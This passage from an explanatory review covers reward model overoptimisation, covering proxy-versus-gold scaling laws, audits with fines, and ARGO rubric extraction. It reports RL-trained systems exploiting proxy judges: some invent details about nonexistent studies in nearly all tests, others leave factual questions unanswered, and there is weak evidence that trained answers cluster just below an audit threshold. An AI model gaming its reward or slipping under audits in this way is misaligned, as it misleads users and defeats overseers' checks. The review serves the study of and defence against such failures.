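$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

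where RL stands for reinforcement learning and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Random error alone would not produce this decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, a share $r^2$ of any rise in the proxy score is, on average, a rise in the gold score. That share is 40% for a correlation of 0.633 and only 2% for 0.154, but it is never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a change of distribution. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and strong optimisation then produces answers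 so long that extra length no longer helps. A transferred judge is more prone to this problem because the texts it scores are outside its training distribution even before optimisation.

The gold model's scores are only a substitute for human judgement. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but doesn't measure any gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to correlate with one another, so results with a gold model may not carry over to people.

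Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they prove that the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, stronger optimisation can't raise this limit, and extra data raises it only slowly. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and the best gain from up to 8,192 candidates grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. They haven't yet tested this with human ratings or by actually training a system.

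Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalise across prompts. For a transferred judge it would be small, though the logarithm makes the effect of a small $p$ look mild. In their model, irrelevant comparisons provide no information, but comparisons from another domain can do more harm by teaching the judge a rule that is wrong in the new domain.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when systems learned directly from preference pairs, and correcting for length did not prevent it.

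### Training moves the texts away from the judge's domain

Best-of-n selection chooses among answers that the original system would write anyway, but training changes the system, so it can start writing many texts that it almost never wrote before. Even careful checks of the judge on the original outputs are therefore weak evidence of how well it scores the new ones. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and systems the central obstacle in reward modelling. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, training runs often look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, even as results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

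Wang, Du and colleagues published a controlled study of this effect, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, in October 2026. They trained proxy reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, drawn from three language model families, on the same pool of preference pairs. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models supplied the gold score, and prompted judges from a fourth family checked it. For the reinforcement learning runs, they chose a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that had the same accuracy, 79.8% of pairs. Both correlated with the gold score at about 0.71.

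Their main measure is the share of the gain in proxy score that comes without a matching gain in gold score. If scores are in standard deviations, the selection formula predicts a share of $1-r$, or about 29% here. With best-of-n selection at a KL divergence of 4, or roughly 150 candidates, the shares for the four combinations of system and proxy were 24%, 28%, 34% and 37%. The formula therefore worked quite well for selection, and gold scores didn't start to fall at any number of candidates up to 256.

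Reinforcement learning moved the system much further from the original than picking the best of 256 did, with a KL divergence of 112 to 261 after 600 training steps, compared with about 4.5. By then, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score levelled off around step 370 but didn't collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original system.

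The two proxies were equally accurate on held-out pairs, but the systems trained on them behaved very differently. Systems trained on the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws or companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained on the Llama proxy did so much less often, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

### Auditing a share of the training answers

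Wang and colleagues then tested whether occasional checks could keep training on course. They replaced the proxy score of each audited answer with

$$z_g - F\max(0,\ z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

where $z_p$ and $z_g$ are the proxy and gold scores, $F$ is the size of the fine and $\tau$ is a tolerance. They set $\tau$ so that the proxy overrated only a tenth of the original system's answers by more than that. In the random audits with fines, the fine multiplied by the audit probability was always 1, so rarer audits carried heavier fines. Two prompted judges compared the final answers with the original system's.

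| Training condition | Answers audited | Win rate against the original system | Proxy gain not matched by gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 8% | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −26% |
| Length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 60% |
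| Lower score of two proxies | 0% | 61.4% | 22% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare ones with large fines. Each tenfold increase in audit probability raised the win rate by about four points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). The rare audits halved the unmatched share but hardly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues think a few very large fines made the training signal erratic. An audit also adds gold information, but replacing the score at 5% probability without a fine gave only 68.0%, so the fines probably contributed too.

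The targeted audits checked answers on which two proxies from different families disagreed strongly. They did 2.3 points better than random audits at a 5% rate, but the interval runs from −1.0 to 5.3, and the number of targeted audits grew during training because the proxies increasingly disagreed. There was also weak evidence that the trained system's answers clustered just below the audit threshold. Random audits have no such threshold, and the number needed is predictable.

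The length penalty and the combination of two proxies both gave worse results than training without audits. This doesn't rule out better versions of either, since the team tested them on only one pairing of system and proxy, with two runs each. The systems were also small, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger ones.

Replacing the gold model with people would be expensive. Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so auditing 5% would take about 15,000 human scores and auditing 20% about 61,000. Human scores are also noisier than the gold scores, so subtracting them from the proxy's scores would penalize some good answers by mistake. On tasks that people can't judge, random audits by people would offer no protection.

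### Ranking systems, training them and finding rare failures

Each use of a judge tolerates different errors. The table applies the normal model to the two judges from the review example.

| | r = 0.154 | r = 0.633 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts needed per system to detect an average quality gap of 0.2 standard deviations | 8,400 | 500 |
| Average gain from the best of 16 | 0.27 | 1.12 |
| Share of the worst 1% of texts found by reading the lowest-scoring 5% | 11% | 52% |

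When comparing the average quality of systems, a developer can compensate for a weak judge by scoring more texts, because unrelated errors cancel out. (In the table, the expected gap in scores must be two standard errors.) More texts don't remove a consistent bias, however. Wang and colleagues found that proxies overrated systems from their own model family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.154, a true quality gap of 0.2 produces a score gap of only 0.03, so a bias of that size could easily reverse the ranking. Even with a correlation of 0.633, the score gap is only 0.13.

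Training also averages over many texts, so random errors mostly slow it down. Systematic errors do more damage in training than in a comparison of fixed systems because training makes the kinds of text the judge overrates more common. An error that affects one answer in a thousand at the start barely changes the judge's average accuracy, but it may affect a large share of answers later.

Finding rare failures depends on the scores of individual texts, so averaging doesn't help. Even with a correlation of 0.633, staff who read the lowest-scoring 5% of texts would miss nearly half of the worst 1%, and about nine in ten of the texts they read would not be in that group. If the judge scores a new genre one standard deviation too high, staff using the old cut-off would find 11% of the worst texts in that genre instead of 52%, even though the correlation is unchanged. The share found could be lower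 than either figure if the most harmful outputs are well written and the judge gives them high scores.

### Turning a reward model into a readable rubric

Some systematic errors might be easier to find if people could read a judge's criteria. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's preferences. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and a second uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that lead the second model to choices closest to the reward model's. The model that writes the rubrics also gets feedback on which earlier attempts worked.

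The team applied ARGO to reward models trained on two groups of people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. A top rubric for A described concrete results such as code or lists as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also indicated that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that sounded confident and accepted the user's premise. The rubric for B put more weight on accuracy and penalised invented details. The groups saw different prompts and answers, so the difference doesn't come only from their preferences. In a third case, a reward model for web pages gave a higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons.

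A developer could use rubrics like these to spot criteria that won't suit a new domain before training a system on the judge's scores. But a plausible rubric can still be incomplete. On Population A, agreement across pairs was about 76%. The method also learns a single rubric per domain, which Sodhi and colleagues say may be too coarse for a domain that includes both sales reports and legal documents.

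Agreement between the rubric and the reward model also doesn't prove that the model uses the rubric's criteria. If long answers usually contain more examples, a rubric that rewards examples will agree with a reward model that rewards length. The search uses existing pairs of answers, so it may miss errors that appear only after training produces new kinds of text. It is unclear whether removing a criterion from the rubric would lead to a better-behaved system, and the team calls for experiments that train systems on edited rubrics.

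### Checking a judge before and during use

Before relying on a transferred judge, a developer needs new human ratings from the target domain. The texts should come from the system that the judge will score, and the raters and the question they are asked should match the intended use. With 200 independent texts, a correlation of 0.5 can be estimated to within about 0.1 in either direction. At least some of the texts need several raters so that the developer can estimate the noise ceiling.

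The developer can use the same ratings to calculate the length baseline and the ceiling. A judge's correlation of 0.45 is poor if character count alone reaches 0.40, but quite good if character count reaches 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.55. The developer should calculate all three numbers separately for each genre and, if the judge will be used for selection, among answers to the same prompt.

Calibration needs a separate check that texts with the same judge score have the same average human rating in every genre. If the judge ranks texts correctly within each genre but scores some genres too high or too low, the developer can correct the scores or set a separate cut-off for each genre. If the ranking is wrong, training the judge on new ratings may still fix it, as about a thousand ratings did for one translation metric (see "Translation metrics and essay scorers on unfamiliar material"). The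 developer must then keep other ratings aside for testing.

A judge that selects among many candidates also needs testing on the texts it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers determines the result of optimisation. Gui and colleagues checked whether the four top-scoring answers out of 32 were better than the average answer to the same prompt. If they weren't, the team used half the data to choose a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to test it. The check predicted where a limit would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did, so it is worth adding to the other measures but doesn't replace them.

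Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no human labels. It splits the scores into two groups and assumes that the higher-scoring group contains the correct answers. That assumption may not hold for a transferred judge.

The checks have to continue on new outputs throughout training, because a single early check can miss later problems. In the run by Wang and colleagues, an audit at step 50 would have found almost nothing wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends evaluating the feedback separately from the system's abilities, because a change in either can raise the score. At regular intervals, people who can't see the judge's scores should compare a random sample of new answers with the original system's. With 300 comparisons, a win rate near 70% has a margin of error of about five points, so a small decline could go unnoticed for a while.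 If the judge's scores keep rising and the win rate in human comparisons doesn't, the developer can stop, return to an earlier version or retrain the judge on fresh ratings. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining at regular intervals should reduce overoptimisation, assuming each round behaves like the first.
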